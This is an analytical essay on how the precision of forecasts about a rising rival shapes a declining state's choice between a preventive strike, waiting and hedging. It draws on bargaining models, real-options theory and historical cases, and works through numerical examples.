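# Forecast precision and the timing of preventive strikes against a rising rival

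## The choice between striking now and waiting

A state that expects a rival to overtake it can use force to stop the rise while it is still ahead, or it can wait and see whether the rise comes at all. Writers on the subject call the first state the declining state and the second the rising rival. The decline is relative. Levy (1987) pointed out in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* that a state can be declining in this sense while its own strength grows, provided the rival's grows faster. The window is the period in which a strike can still prevent the shift in power with losses the declining state can bear.

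One hypothesis is that the choice depends on how precisely the state can forecast its rival's rise. If the forecast is vague, leaders will wait and hedge with limited measures, such as containment, defences and alliances, that reduce the harm of a power shift. If the forecast is precise, they will strike just before the opportunity ends, because by then they have little left to learn and striking earlier would have brought the war's losses sooner. Advanced AI is a newer possible cause of a sudden rise in power.

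In remarks published by Zeringue (2017) about his book *Over the Horizon*, the political scientist David Edelstein describes "now-or-later dilemmas". Britain in the 1920s, for example, could take on the burden of constraining Germany at once or put it off. Takshashila's review of the book, *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, explains the reasoning for delay. A rising power may stall, or its aims may turn out to be tolerable, so a state that acts at once may suffer heavy losses to remove a threat that would never have appeared, and lose some profitable cooperation as well. A second review, the Modern War Institute's *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, stresses Edelstein's finding that preventive wars happen less often than the standard theory predicts. It also fairly criticizes the book for giving no way to measure leaders' time horizons, on which the whole argument depends. In Edelstein's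 account, vague unease becomes a definite risk when the rival's intentions start to look different, and forecasts of its strength may not have changed. The cases therefore only loosely support a claim about forecasts of power.

Most models of preventive war assume that states know future power shifts in advance. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead assumes that states estimate these shifts from past and present capabilities. Wars still occur in its model, but less often than the older models predict. However, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro reach nearly the opposite conclusion for rivals that can hide a build-up, according to Kocher's summary of their work in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*.

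### Preventive and pre-emptive strikes

A preventive strike aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive strike aims to hit first because the attacker believes the rival is about to attack. Levy, in *Preventive War*, distinguishes the two partly by what the attacker wants. The pre-emptor would rather have no war but believes it is unavoidable, whereas the preventer wants a war soon to avoid risking a worse one later.

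The distinction between pre-emptive and preventive attacks does not depend on their size. Levy's 1987 article applies it to everything from a surgical raid to all-out war. Levy counts Israel's 1967 attack on Egyptian airfields as pre-emptive and its 1981 raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as preventive. A preventive strike can be as small as sabotage, although Levy lists covert action, along with arming and finding allies, as an alternative to preventive war.

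According to a footnote in the 1987 article, the less time a declining state has to arm or find allies, the more its position resembles that of a state expecting an attack, and the stronger its incentive to use force. This makes the hypothesis harder to test than it looks. "The window closes next spring" is a more precise forecast than "the window closes some time in the next twenty years", but it also gives an earlier date, so a strike that follows it might be due more to the date than to the precision.

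Levy also prefers to speak of a preventive motivation rather than of preventive wars as a class, and knows of no war for which that motivation was sufficient by itself. If that is right, a more precise forecast should at most make a state more willing to fight, and war would still require other causes.

### Why the two sides cannot simply make a deal

War is expensive, so it is puzzling that sensible leaders ever fight one. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two parties who can either agree on how to split $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning the full amount, so a fight is worth $30 on average to each. Both would therefore do better with any split that gives each more than $30. A preventive strike raises the same puzzle, because it is unclear why the rising rival would not buy the declining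 state off.

A rising rival could offer payments to avert a strike, but it would have to continue them after it had become strong. By then it would have little reason to keep paying, and no authority above states could force it to. This is the commitment problem. The rising rival cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, so a bargain that both sides would prefer to war may not hold.

Two periods are enough to model this choice. In each period, the two states divide a prize worth 1, such as territory or the income from it. The winner of a war in the first period takes both periods' prizes. The declining state wins with probability pH if it fights now and with a lower probability, pL, if it fights later. War costs the declining state cD and the rival cR. Fighting now is therefore worth 2pH − cD to the declining state.

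Peace can give it, at best, the whole of the first prize, which is 1. In the second period the rival could expect 1 − pL − cR from a war, so it will accept nothing less than that, and the declining state can keep at most the remainder, pL + cR. It fights now if

2pH − cD > 1 + pL + cR.

Suppose that pH is 0.9 and that war costs each side 0.1. Fighting now is then worth 1.7 to the declining state. If its chance of winning will fall to a pL of 0.3, peace is worth at most 1.4 and the state fights. If pL is 0.7, peace can be worth 1.8 and a peaceful bargain is possible. The state fights whenever pL is below 0.6.

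In the case that ends in war, a deal that gave 1.75 to the declining state and 0.25 to the rival over the two periods would leave both better off than fighting, which gives the rival an expected 0.1. But even if the rival gave up the entire first prize, it would still have to hand over 0.75 of the second. Both sides can see in advance that it would refuse, because it would keep only 0.25 when it could get 0.6 by fighting at that point.

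The result also depends on which state makes the offers. In the calculation that gives 1.8, the declining state makes them and keeps whatever the rival does not insist on, as in Powell (2006), *War as a Commitment Problem*. If the rising rival makes the offers instead, as in Fearon's model, the declining state gets only what a war in the second period would be worth to it, 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The value of peace then falls to 1.6, and the declining state fights over the smaller shift too. So "peace" in the milder case means that a workable bargain exists, though the two states could still fail to reach it.

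Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the rival's position improves, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides together would save by not fighting. In the example, the saving is 0.2, the sum of the two costs. What the rival could get by fighting rises by more than this, from 0.1 to 0.6, if pL is 0.3, but by less, from 0.1 to 0.2, if pL is 0.7. The speed of the rise matters as well as its size, because a rise spread over many periods may never exceed the saving in any one of them. Powell also works out the case where the states divide a prize indefinitely, war destroys a fraction d of its value, and the rival's chance of winning jumps once by an amount Δ. If the states care almost as much about the future as about the present, the declining state fights whenever Δ(1 − d) is greater than d. If war destroys a fifth of the value, a jump of more than 25 percentage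 points is enough.

A declining state may strike even if it never expects the rival to attack, because, as Fearon stresses, it fears the peace it will have to accept once the rival is stronger. The rival has reason to give away some of its new strength, if it can, because that may save it from attack. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way, in which states that gained territory sometimes let others make matching gains.

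Both states in the two-period model know the odds, the costs and the date of the shift. The forecast is therefore perfectly precise whether pL is 0.3 or 0.7, yet peace is possible at 0.7. A precise forecast leads to a strike only if it is also bad enough. The model cannot show when a state would strike within a window, because it contains only one moment at which a strike could prevent the shift.

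### What a forecast can be vague about

Real leaders may not know whether the rival's rise will happen, how large it will be, when it will come, or how long a strike would still work. A forecast can be precise about one of these and useless for the others.

Some expected rises never happen. Kocher notes that the Japanese and German economies grew fast relative to the American one in the 1980s, but neither country chose to build a powerful military, and the United States never treated them as security threats. The Modern War Institute reviewer similarly notes that China's growth could stall for many reasons. A strike against a rival that was never going to rise brings the same losses as any other strike and prevents nothing. Waiting has its most obvious appeal in such cases, because a state that waits can decide when it knows more. Economists call this benefit option value.

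Doubt about size works differently. In the two-period example, the decision depends on whether pL is above or below 0.6. War is the better choice at every value between 0.3 and 0.5, and peace is possible at every value between 0.7 and 0.9, so a forecast of either range is enough to decide, even though both are equally vague. Only a range that includes values on both sides of 0.6 leaves the decision open, and a sharper forecast could then favor either war or peace. This is a problem for the hypothesis, because the effect of new information depends on which side of 0.6 it places pL.

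Leaders often have to infer the size of a coming shift in power from what they can observe. Levy suggests that they take the speed of a rival's rise as a sign of how far it will go. This inference is hardest when the rival gains strength in a single step, and Levy's clearest example is nuclear weapons. The balance of power may barely change while the rival builds them, then change a great deal at once.

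The timing of a shift in power can be easier to forecast than its size. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, according to Levy, its leaders feared the completion of the trans-Siberian railway, the expansion of Russia's Far Eastern fleet and the fortification of Port Arthur. Observers can tell roughly when a railway will be finished, but general economic growth has no such end point.

But the window for a strike can close before the rival's rise. The rival may bury or disperse its facilities long before they yield any usable strength, and after that a strike achieves little. The attacker's own prospects can also change from week to week. Fearon reports that at the imperial council that decided on war in February 1904, the Japanese chief of staff put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty if the attack began immediately, while the navy asked for two more weeks to even the odds at sea. The choice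 also depends on how long the effect of a strike would last. Levy argues that if the rival could rebuild within a few years, the benefit may be too temporary to justify the risk. A state that knows exactly when its rival will cross a threshold may still have no idea how long a raid would delay it.

The rival's intentions are a separate unknown, because they concern what it will do with its strength. Fearon's argument does not depend on uncertainty about intentions, since the two states in it understand each other's motives perfectly and may still fight. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that may gain a decisive advantage and another that does not know whether the first is restrained or aggressive. In one outcome, only the restrained type sends a signal, and the other state attacks only if it receives none. *Hedging for Better Bets* finds that limited containment can also help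 reveal intentions, because it reduces what a rising state can gain by pretending to be friendly and so makes friendly behaviour easier to believe. Evidence of this kind could lead a state to call off a strike even if its forecast of the rival's power remained just as precise and unfavourable.

But hedging costs money. Powell points out that a state may prefer war, even when no shift in power is coming, if arming indefinitely to deter an attack would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat.

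### Precision, accuracy and calibration

A forecast is precise if it allows only a narrow range of outcomes, and accurate if events turn out close to it. Suppose one team of analysts expects a rival to overtake in four to six years, and another expects it in two to twenty. If it happens in the ninth year, only the second team was right, though its forecast was less precise. A forecast can also contain an exact number without being precise. For example, "a 50 per cent chance that the rise happens" gives both outcomes equal odds.

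Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated team gives events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them happen. A well-calibrated team can still be of little use to its leaders. If one in ten suspected weapons programmes produces a weapon, analysts who give every programme a 10 per cent chance are perfectly calibrated, but their leaders can't tell from the forecasts which programme to worry about.

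Leaders have to act before anyone can check the forecast against events, so their decision depends on how precise the forecast is and how much they trust it. Its accuracy determines whether they will regret what they did. Overprecision, or more certainty than the evidence supports, can therefore lead to a strike as readily as real knowledge can. In 2003 the Bush administration believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme, but as Kocher recounts, he had none. A good record of calibration would give some protection against such errors, but few states can build one on this subject because rivals seldom overtake them. With four cases, nobody could reliably distinguish analysts whose 90 per cent ranges contain the true value nine times in ten from analysts whose ranges contain it six times in ten.

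## What waiting and hedging are worth when the rise is in doubt

A state that waits accepts some risk to learn more about its rival. Companies face a similar choice when they can put off an investment. Economists call the right to invest later a real option, by analogy with an option to buy shares. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel 1982) begins with the example of a government planning a canal through Everglades National Park. Building the canal would permanently ruin the park's ecology, while putting it off would leave the government free to build next year. The government should therefore wait until the expected benefits exceed the costs by some margin, because building also removes the option not to build.

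In their model, the value of a project drifts up and down at random, and a company can pay a fixed cost to build it at any time. Suppose the value has no trend, the interest rate is 2 per cent, and the yearly variance is 0.02, about half that of the stock market at the time. The company should then wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. Higher variance makes waiting more valuable, because the company gains if the value rises and can choose not to build if it falls. Even if the company expects the project to lose a quarter of its value within a year, it may do best to wait until the project is worth 20 per cent more than it costs.

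Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) sets out this approach at book length, but an older version, in Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), carries over most easily to strikes. It compares the cost of a short delay with the chance that acting now will prove a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. An investor should act only if the delay costs more. Good news about the project doesn't affect the comparison, because an investor who had already built wouldn't regret it.

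Bernanke adds that doubt gives no reason to wait unless something will soon reduce it, so a vague forecast does not always favor waiting. If a state's forecast will be just as vague next year, the state gains nothing by waiting and may as well choose now between striking and living with the rise.

Two forecasts can also give the same probability but differ in how much new evidence would change them. Bernanke illustrates this with an urn of black and white marbles, where the share of white marbles is the investor's current estimate and each new observation adds one marble. Suppose a state puts the chance of a real rise at 50 per cent and would drop the idea of a strike if its estimate fell below 40. With one white marble and one black, a single black marble lowers the estimate to 33 per cent, so waiting for one more observation could change the decision. With ten of each, it would take six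 black marbles in a row. Leaders who think they have twenty marbles when they have two will see little point in waiting, and this is one way overprecision could lead to a strike.

### When missing the window is also final

The basic investment model assumes that the chance to build never expires. A declining state usually has only a limited time to strike, and it can't undo either a strike or a missed chance.

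Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes the same dilemma in pollution policy. A power company that installs expensive filters can't recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, so the chance that they could turn out to be very harmful is a reason to act early. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects, so it can err in either direction.

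A small example shows how the two effects trade off in a decision to strike. A strike costs the declining state C = 40, and an unstopped rise costs it L = 100. The rise is real with probability p. If the state waits, it will learn for certain whether the rise is real. But if it is real, there is a probability q that the window closes before the answer comes. Striking now costs 40 whatever the truth. Waiting costs nothing if the rise was never real. If it is real, the state pays for a later strike when the window is still open and suffers the rise when it isn't. The average cost of waiting is therefore

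p[C + q(L − C)].

When p is 0.5, waiting has an expected loss of 20 + 30q, so it is better than striking as long as q is below 2/3. When p is 0.9, the expected loss from waiting is 36 + 54q, and waiting is better only if q is below about 0.07. Bernanke's rule gives the same thresholds. It compares the expected loss from a mistaken strike, (1 − p)C, with the expected extra loss from delay, pq(L − C). These are 20 and 30q when p is 0.5, and 4 and 54q when p is 0.9.

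So a state can tolerate a lot of risk of being late when the odds of a rise are even, but very little when it is nearly sure of the rise. This is the example's best support for the hypothesis. But a forecast of p = 0.1 is as certain as one of 0.9, and at 0.1 the state loses at most 10 by waiting. Confidence that the rise is real removes the case for waiting, but a forecast can become more certain without making the rise seem more likely.

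McDonald and Siegel consider a project that may suddenly become worthless, for instance because a competitor brings out a better product. They find that this possibility works like a higher interest rate and makes waiting worth less. But in their calculation the project vanishes at random, whether or not it was a good one. When a state delays and its window for a strike closes, it loses something only if the rival was really going to rise and the strike was therefore needed.

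The example assumes that strikes always work, which favors striking. If one strike in five fails, leaving the state with both the cost of the strike and the full loss from the rise, then with p at 0.5 striking now costs 50 on average, the same as never striking. Waiting costs 30 + 20q, so it is better for any q below 1. The example also assumes that a later strike costs no more than an early one, which favors waiting. If strikes always work but a later strike costs 60 because the rival has used the time to disperse its facilities, waiting again costs 30 + 20q. The state should then strike at once if q is above 1/2, rather than above 2/3 as in the original example.

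Several studies in Pindyck's review of global warming research found that the irreversible cost of acting too early mattered more than the irreversible damage from acting too late, so uncertainty favored going slowly. In Pindyck's own models, adopting a policy commits society to its cost for good, whereas a short delay adds only a short period's emissions. The same reasoning applies to a rival whose economy gains a little each year, since waiting another year loses little, but not to a rival that might finish a decisive weapon next month.

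In studies that allow for a catastrophe, early action can be worthwhile, but only if pollution strongly affects the catastrophe's likelihood. Pindyck describes a model by Clarke and Reed in which a catastrophe that is equally likely at any level of pollution is a reason to pollute more now, because restraint would not prevent it. Similar reasoning supports Levy's doubts about striking a rival that could soon rebuild, however terrible its rise might be.

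### How a better forecast changes the number of strikes

Now suppose the state would learn nothing by waiting. A strike brings a loss of C, and never striking brings an average loss of pL. The state strikes if p is above C/L, which is 0.4 in the example.

A state that has a perfect forecast in good time strikes only when the rise is real. If p is 0.5, it strikes half the time, while a state without the forecast always strikes. If p is 0.3, it strikes 30 per cent of the time, while the uninformed state never strikes. A perfect forecast thus makes strikes rarer when p is above C/L and more frequent when it is below. The forecast leaves the state better off either way, and it is worth most when p equals C/L, where it cuts the average cost from 40 to 16.

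Real forecasts are seldom perfect. Suppose analysts raise the alarm for 80 per cent of real rises and 20 per cent of false ones.

| Chance that the rise is real | Forecast | How often the state strikes | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 100% | 40 |
| 50% | 80% reliable | 50% | 30 |
| 50% | Perfect | 50% | 20 |
| 30% | None | 0% | 30 |
| 30% | 80% reliable | 38% | 21.2 |
| 30% | Perfect | 30% | 12 |

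When the chance of a real rise is 30 per cent, the state strikes more often on the imperfect forecast than on the perfect one. Out of 100 suspected rises, 30 are real and 70 are not. The analysts raise the alarm for 24 of the real ones and 14 of the false ones. Of these 38 alarms, 63 per cent are correct, which is above the 40 per cent threshold for striking, so the state strikes all 38 times. With the perfect forecast, it would strike 30 times.

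Less reliable analysts would have no effect. If they were right 60 per cent of the time, only 39 per cent of their alarms would be correct, and the state would ignore them. At 61 per cent, their alarms are just reliable enough for the state to act on. It then strikes in about 46 cases out of 100, and about 27 of those strikes hit a rival that was never going to rise. The number of strikes falls as forecasts improve further, reaching 30 when forecasts are perfect. So when the chance of a rise is fairly low, forecasts that are barely good enough to act on lead to the most strikes.

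An uninformed state that waits for news strikes only if the rise is real and the window is still open when it finds out, which happens with probability p(1 − q). If both p and q are 0.5, the state waits and ends up striking a quarter of the time. A perfect forecast that arrived in time would double that. Better forecasts therefore reduce strikes only when the state would otherwise have struck at once. That requires p to be above C/L and q to be high enough that striking at once is better than waiting. The threshold for q is 2/3 if p is 0.5, but only about 0.07 if p is 0.9.

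Doubt about the size of a rise has much the same effect. Suppose the rise is certain and the state will lose either 20 or 100 from it, with equal odds. The average loss is 60, so an uninformed state strikes, while an informed one strikes only if the loss will be 100. If the possible losses are instead 10 and 60, the average is 35 and the uninformed state holds back, so a better forecast adds strikes. Waiting is less attractive when only the size of the rise is in doubt than when the whole rise is, because the state loses something even if the rise turns out to be small. With losses of 20 and 100, waiting is better only if the chance of losing the window is below 1/3.

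The analysis so far does not let the rival make an offer. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) models two states that bargain while chance determines whether one of them obtains a new weapon. In the model, even a very large shift in power does not lead to war if it is unlikely enough, because the rival can compensate the other state for the risk. In our example, with p at 0.5 and nothing to learn by waiting, the state facing the rival loses 50 if it never strikes and 40 if it strikes, so a payment of more than 10 would be enough to prevent the strike. Bas and Coe also point out that states in their model act on expected shifts, so they sometimes attack a rival that would never have obtained the weapon and sometimes hold back from one that does obtain it.

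### Why declining states so often wait

In the cases Edelstein studies in *Over the Horizon*, declining states often cooperated with the states overtaking them. The rising states were Germany in the late nineteenth century and again between the world wars, the United States around 1900, and the Soviet Union at the start of the Cold War. Edelstein argues that uncertainty and the benefits of cooperation lead governments to put off dealing with distant threats, and that they sometimes regret having given the rival time to grow.

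Gains from cooperation can change the decision in the example even if the state learns nothing new about the rival. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.8, the loss is 44 from waiting and 40 from a strike, so the state should strike. If trade with the rival would bring in 6 while the state waits, the loss from waiting falls to 38, and the state should wait.

A rising state often has its own reasons to delay. In a passage quoted by Zeringue, Edelstein writes that Germany in the 1920s had to decide whether to press its claims now or later. Britain was preoccupied with short-term economic troubles. Edelstein attributes their unexpected cooperation to how each resolved its dilemma.

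Leaders can also choose to wait because they give less weight to distant losses. Suppose the rival's rise would bring a loss of 100 in twenty years, while a strike would bring a loss of 40 today. A leader who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year values the later loss at about 38 now, and so wouldn't strike even if the rise were certain. At 3 per cent, the later loss is equal to about 55 now, and the leader would strike if the chance of a real rise were above 72 per cent. Two governments with the same intelligence reports could therefore reach opposite decisions because they discount the future at different rates.

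Edelstein's cases are limited evidence about forecasts because a government may wait for several reasons. It may doubt the rise, profit from trade, or have leaders who don't care what happens in twenty years. A sharper forecast of the rival's power would probably change its mind only if it was waiting out of doubt. The Modern War Institute review criticizes the lack of a measure of time horizons, and without one it is hard to tell these reasons apart in the historical record.

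If doubt is the main reason preventive war is rare, though, its rarity partly reflects how little leaders knew. Better forecasts would then lead to more strikes by states that are waiting for news or that think a rise too unlikely to justify a strike.

### Hedging

A state can also hedge. Where the expected rise comes from AI, for example, it can make its own institutions harder to disrupt.

Take again the case where p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, so that the expected loss is 44 from waiting and 40 from a strike. Suppose a hedge brings a certain loss of 5 but reduces the loss from an unstopped rise from 100 to 70. Waiting with the hedge then has an expected loss of 5 + 0.5[40 + 0.8 × 30], or 37, so the state no longer has reason to strike. When p is 0.5, waiting with this hedge is better than a strike whenever there is any chance of learning the truth in time. If q is below 1/3, the hedge adds more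 to the expected loss than it removes, and the state does better to wait without it.

The hedge also raises the threshold C/L from 0.4 to about 0.57, so the state will strike only if the forecast is more alarming. But if p is 0.9, the same hedge brings the cost of waiting to 41 + 27q, which exceeds the cost of a strike even if q is zero. A low-cost hedge can therefore prevent a strike when the rise is in serious doubt, but not when it is nearly certain. This is close to what the hypothesis predicts, though here too the bad news in the forecast, and not its precision alone, leads to the strike.

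Some hedges help by giving the state better information. *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article by the political scientist Brandon Yoder, models how limited containment can expose a rival that is pretending to be friendly.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hostile rival could seize something worth 4 by pressing its claims now, or cooperate for the time being and take something worth 10 once it has grown. It will cooperate, so the declining state can't tell it from a friendly rival. If the declining state applies limited containment even to a rival that cooperates, and this reduces the later prize to 3, the hostile rival does better to take the 4 at once, which reveals that it is hostile. A friendly rival doesn't want the prize, so it keeps cooperating, and its cooperation is now evidence that it is friendly.

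In Yoder's model, these signals are informative enough to dissuade the declining state from preventive war even when the coming shift in power is large. War is rational only when the state knows that the rival's goals conflict with its own. The drawback is that states with compatible goals compete unnecessarily, though to a limited extent. The result fits the hypothesis rather well, since doubt leads to hedging and certainty can lead to war, but the doubt is about what the rival wants rather than how strong it will become.

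This kind of hedge can be as valuable as one that limits the damage. Suppose it costs 5, leaves L at 100, and brings the answer soon enough to cut q from 0.8 to 0.4. Waiting then costs 5 + 0.5[40 + 0.4 × 60], which is again 37.

Yoder's earlier dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline* (2013), examined four historical cases, including Britain's response to the rise of Germany in the 1890s. The cases largely supported the theory, but leaders had mostly been unaware that they could learn about the rival's intentions through limited opposition. If so, they probably hedged too little, because they valued hedging only for the protection it gave.

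### When a hedge provokes the rival

A rival state may well react to being watched and contained, whereas in an investment problem the price of copper doesn't change because a mining company is watching it. Gauthier (2024), in *The Risk of War*, notes that economists have rarely combined real options with game theory, which deals with opponents who respond to each other. Gauthier combines them to model two countries and a shared resource that one may seize and the other may fight over.

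Hedging could defeat its own purpose, because a rival with no hostile plans may see new alliances and trade restrictions as preparations for an attack and start to arm in earnest. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) bases a theory of diplomacy on this danger. A state that comes to see another as hostile may arm, change its alliances or strike first. Threats are informative because a state will risk that reaction only if it cares enough about the issue. But the same risk can lead a determined state to hide its resolve, and Trager shows that this can lead to war.

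Even slight provocation can spoil the hedge in the example. With q at 0.8, the expected loss from waiting behind the damage-limiting hedge is 5 + 64p. If the hedge raises p from 0.5 to above 0.55, the state would do better to strike at once, and above about 0.61 the hedge is worse than waiting without one. A hedge that only makes the rival hurry does less harm. Even if the rival is then certain to close the window before the answer comes, the expected loss is 40, the same as from a strike. A state planning a hedge should therefore worry more about making a harmless rival dangerous than about speeding up an already dangerous one.

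Yoder's argument for containment assumes that a friendly rival stays friendly while another state contains it. That seems plausible if the measures are mild and the rival expected them anyway, but much less so if they threaten its economy or its government's survival.

Limited measures can also embolden a hostile rival. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, models a state that can slow a rival's build-up by "hassling" it, for example with air raids or cyberattacks. These are small preventive strikes rather than hedges, but both give the state an alternative to full war. A rival that expects only a raid, however, has less to fear from building up. After Iraq turned away weapons inspectors, the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days in December 1998. Schram suggests that Saddam Hussein may have concluded that further defiance would probably bring only similar strikes,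 and so took the risks that ended in the invasion of 2003. In the model, a state can even be right to refuse a free improvement in its ability to carry out such strikes.

Schram and Yoder's later paper, *Putting Yourself Out There*, reaches a more hopeful result, in which limited responses rule out full war and let the rising state show its intentions by holding back. The results may differ because the uncertainty is different. In Schram's earlier model, the rival is unsure how well the other state can hassle it, and being visibly good at hassling can waste the benefit of that uncertainty. In the joint paper, the declining state is unsure what its rival wants, and the availability of limited measures helps it find out. Most real confrontations probably involve both kinds of uncertainty, so neither result is safe to apply by itself.

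Yoder's dissertation argues that a declining state can also learn about a rival without pressing it, by withdrawing from one region and watching what the rival does there. A hostile rival is more likely to reveal its hostility once the state no longer constrains it. Its examples include Britain's withdrawal from the Western Hemisphere around 1900, which the dissertation connects with improved relations with the United States, and the American withdrawal from Eastern Europe, which it connects with the origins of the Cold War. Such a retreat is unlikely to provoke anyone, but if the rival turns out to be hostile, the state will have given up a region to find that out.

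## What changes when only the date is in doubt

A state may be sure that its rival will rise but not know how long it has to prevent this. In that case, the state learns nothing by waiting about whether a strike is needed. Any benefit from delay has to come from something else, and the state must weigh that benefit against the chance of acting too late.

### A known date

Take the same losses as before, C = 40 from a strike and L = 100 from an unstopped rise, so that missing the window adds 60 to the state's loss. Suppose also that each month of delay is worth b to the state, until it strikes or the window closes. A small part of b comes from putting off a loss. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, putting off a loss of 40 by a month is worth about 0.17. Trade with the rival could add much more.

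If the state knows that the window will close at month 24, it should wait until the last moment, however small b is. Striking at month 23 would give up a month's benefit and gain nothing. This is the strongest case for the claim that a precise forecast leads to a late strike. Leaders sometimes have a rough date in mind. In 1914, for example, Germany's leaders expected Russia to finish rearming by 1917.

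### A vague date with the same average

Now suppose the window is equally likely to close at any time from month 0 to month 48. The average closing date is still month 24. The state can see whether the window is open but gets no warning before it closes.

The state's decision depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that the window closes in the next month, given that it is still open. At the start, this is 1 in 48. If the window is still open at month 24, only 24 months remain in which it can close, so the hazard rate rises to 1 in 24. By month 36 it is 1 in 12.

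Each month of delay brings a benefit of b and an expected loss of 60 times the hazard rate. The state should wait while the benefit is larger and strike once the expected loss is at least as large. At the start the expected loss is 60/48, or 1.25 a month, so a state with b = 1 strikes at once. With b = 2 it waits until month 18, when the hazard rate reaches 1 in 30 and the expected loss reaches 2. In general it strikes at month 48 − 60/b, or immediately if that number is negative.

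| Monthly benefit of delay (b) | Strike if the date is known | Strike if the date is vague | Chance that the window closes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 24 | At once | 0% |
| 2 | Month 24 | Month 18 | 37.5% |
| 2.5 | Month 24 | Month 24 | 50% |
| 3 | Month 24 | Month 28 | 58% |

So a vague date can bring a strike forward or push it back, but it pushes the strike back only when the benefit from delay is very large. When b is 2.5, waiting a year is worth 30, or three quarters of the strike's cost. A state whose only reason for delay was the interest of 0.17 a month would strike immediately if the date were vague and wait two years if it were known, which is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts for vague forecasts.

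A vague date can reduce the number of strikes. The state always strikes when it knows the date, but only 42 per cent of the time when the date is vague and b is 3. In the other cases it waits, gambling that it has more time, and the date arrives before it strikes.

Learning the date would be worth a lot to such a state. If b is 2, its best plan with the vague date is worth only 6.75 more than striking at once. If it knew in advance when the window would close, it would gain 48 on average, because it could always wait until the end without being late.

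A somewhat vague forecast can lead to an earlier strike than a very vague one. Suppose b is 3 and analysts narrow the range of dates on which the window could close from months 0–48 to months 12–36. The state now strikes at month 16 instead of month 28. If they narrow the range further, to months 19–29, it strikes at month 19, just before the window could first close. If they know the exact date, it waits until month 24. Better intelligence on the date therefore first brings the strike forward by a year and then delays it by eight months.

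### When the danger does not build up steadily

In the example, the hazard rate rises the longer the window stays open, so waiting eventually stops being worthwhile. Suppose instead that the window has a 1 in 24 chance of closing each month, no matter how long it has been open. The average wait is again 24 months, but the expected loss from delay is now 2.5 every month. Because the state is in the same position each month, it strikes at once if b is less than 2.5 and never strikes if b is greater.

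The danger can also be concentrated around two dates. Say the rival will finish burying its facilities at month 6 if some foreign equipment arrives on time and at month 42 if it doesn't, and the two are equally likely. The average is still month 24. With a b of 1, the state should strike just before month 6. But if it hesitated and the window was still open at month 7, it should then wait almost three more years. An observer could easily think the state had changed its mind about striking.

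If b is 2, the state should wait past month 6, because the chance of another three years of delay outweighs the even risk of missing the window. If it waited only until the hazard rate reached b/60, it would wrongly strike before the first burst, because that rule doesn't account for the safe period that may follow.

### A fixed safety margin

Leaders may find it hard to put a number on b. A planner could instead choose the latest date at which the chance that the window has already closed is no more than 5 per cent. Suppose the forecast follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, centered on month 24. If the standard deviation is 2 months, which means the window has about a two-thirds chance of closing within 2 months of that date, the planner strikes at about month 20.7. If it is 8 months, the planner strikes at about month 10.8.

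Under this rule, a vaguer date always means an earlier strike, because the rule counts the risk of delay but not the benefit. A state that weighed both, with a b of 2, would strike at month 20.2 if the standard deviation were 2, accepting a risk of about 3 per cent, and at month 15.5 if it were 8, accepting a risk of about 14.5 per cent. With these numbers, a fixed margin exaggerates the effect of vagueness by a factor of roughly two, but a vaguer date leads to an earlier strike under both rules. With a standard deviation of 8, the state would wait beyond month 24 only if b exceeded about 6.

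Overprecision about the date unexpectedly leads this planner to strike later, and often not at all. A planner who believes that the standard deviation is 2 months when it is really 8 sets the strike for month 20.7, and the window closes before then about 34 per cent of the time.

### Deciding while evidence is still coming in

Most states will have some doubt about the threat as well as the date. Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, studied a general problem of this kind, with experiments on human and animal decisions in mind. An observer receives a series of weak clues about which of two explanations is true. Waiting for each further clue carries a small time penalty, a wrong answer carries a larger penalty, and a deadline may arrive at any moment.

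They proved that the observer should answer once its confidence reaches a threshold, and that this threshold should fall over time, from strong evidence early on to a slight leaning either way near the end. When they made the deadline vaguer in simulations but kept its average at 40 steps, the thresholds fell sooner, so the observer answered earlier and made more mistakes. If states behaved like this, vague dates would produce more strikes on rivals that were never going to rise.

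Two features of the model limit how far it applies to preventive strikes. The proof requires that, as long as the deadline hasn't arrived, its chance of arriving soon never falls as time passes. This is true of the uniform and normal distributions but not of a danger that comes in two bursts. The model also requires the observer to give one of two answers before time runs out, whereas a state has no date by which it must decide not to strike and can keep watching.

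In *Grab It Before It's Gone*, Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues (2025) analyzed a problem closer to the state's. Someone can claim a prize before it disappears, but has only noisy signals of whether its value is positive or negative. Giving up early never helps, so the only decision is when the evidence is good enough to claim the prize. Under their general assumptions, the required level of confidence needn't fall steadily over time.

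The deadline in this model can depend on what the prize is worth. The example is a company interviewing a job applicant, where a strong candidate is likely to accept another offer sooner than a weak one. The same may be true of rivals, because a state that is serious about building a weapon will probably also hurry to protect its facilities. If so, a window that stays open is evidence that the rival is not serious. Suppose a rival is equally likely to be serious or not, and the window has a 10 per cent chance of closing each month if the rival is serious but never closes otherwise. If the window is still open after a year, the chance that the rival is serious has dropped to 22 per cent.

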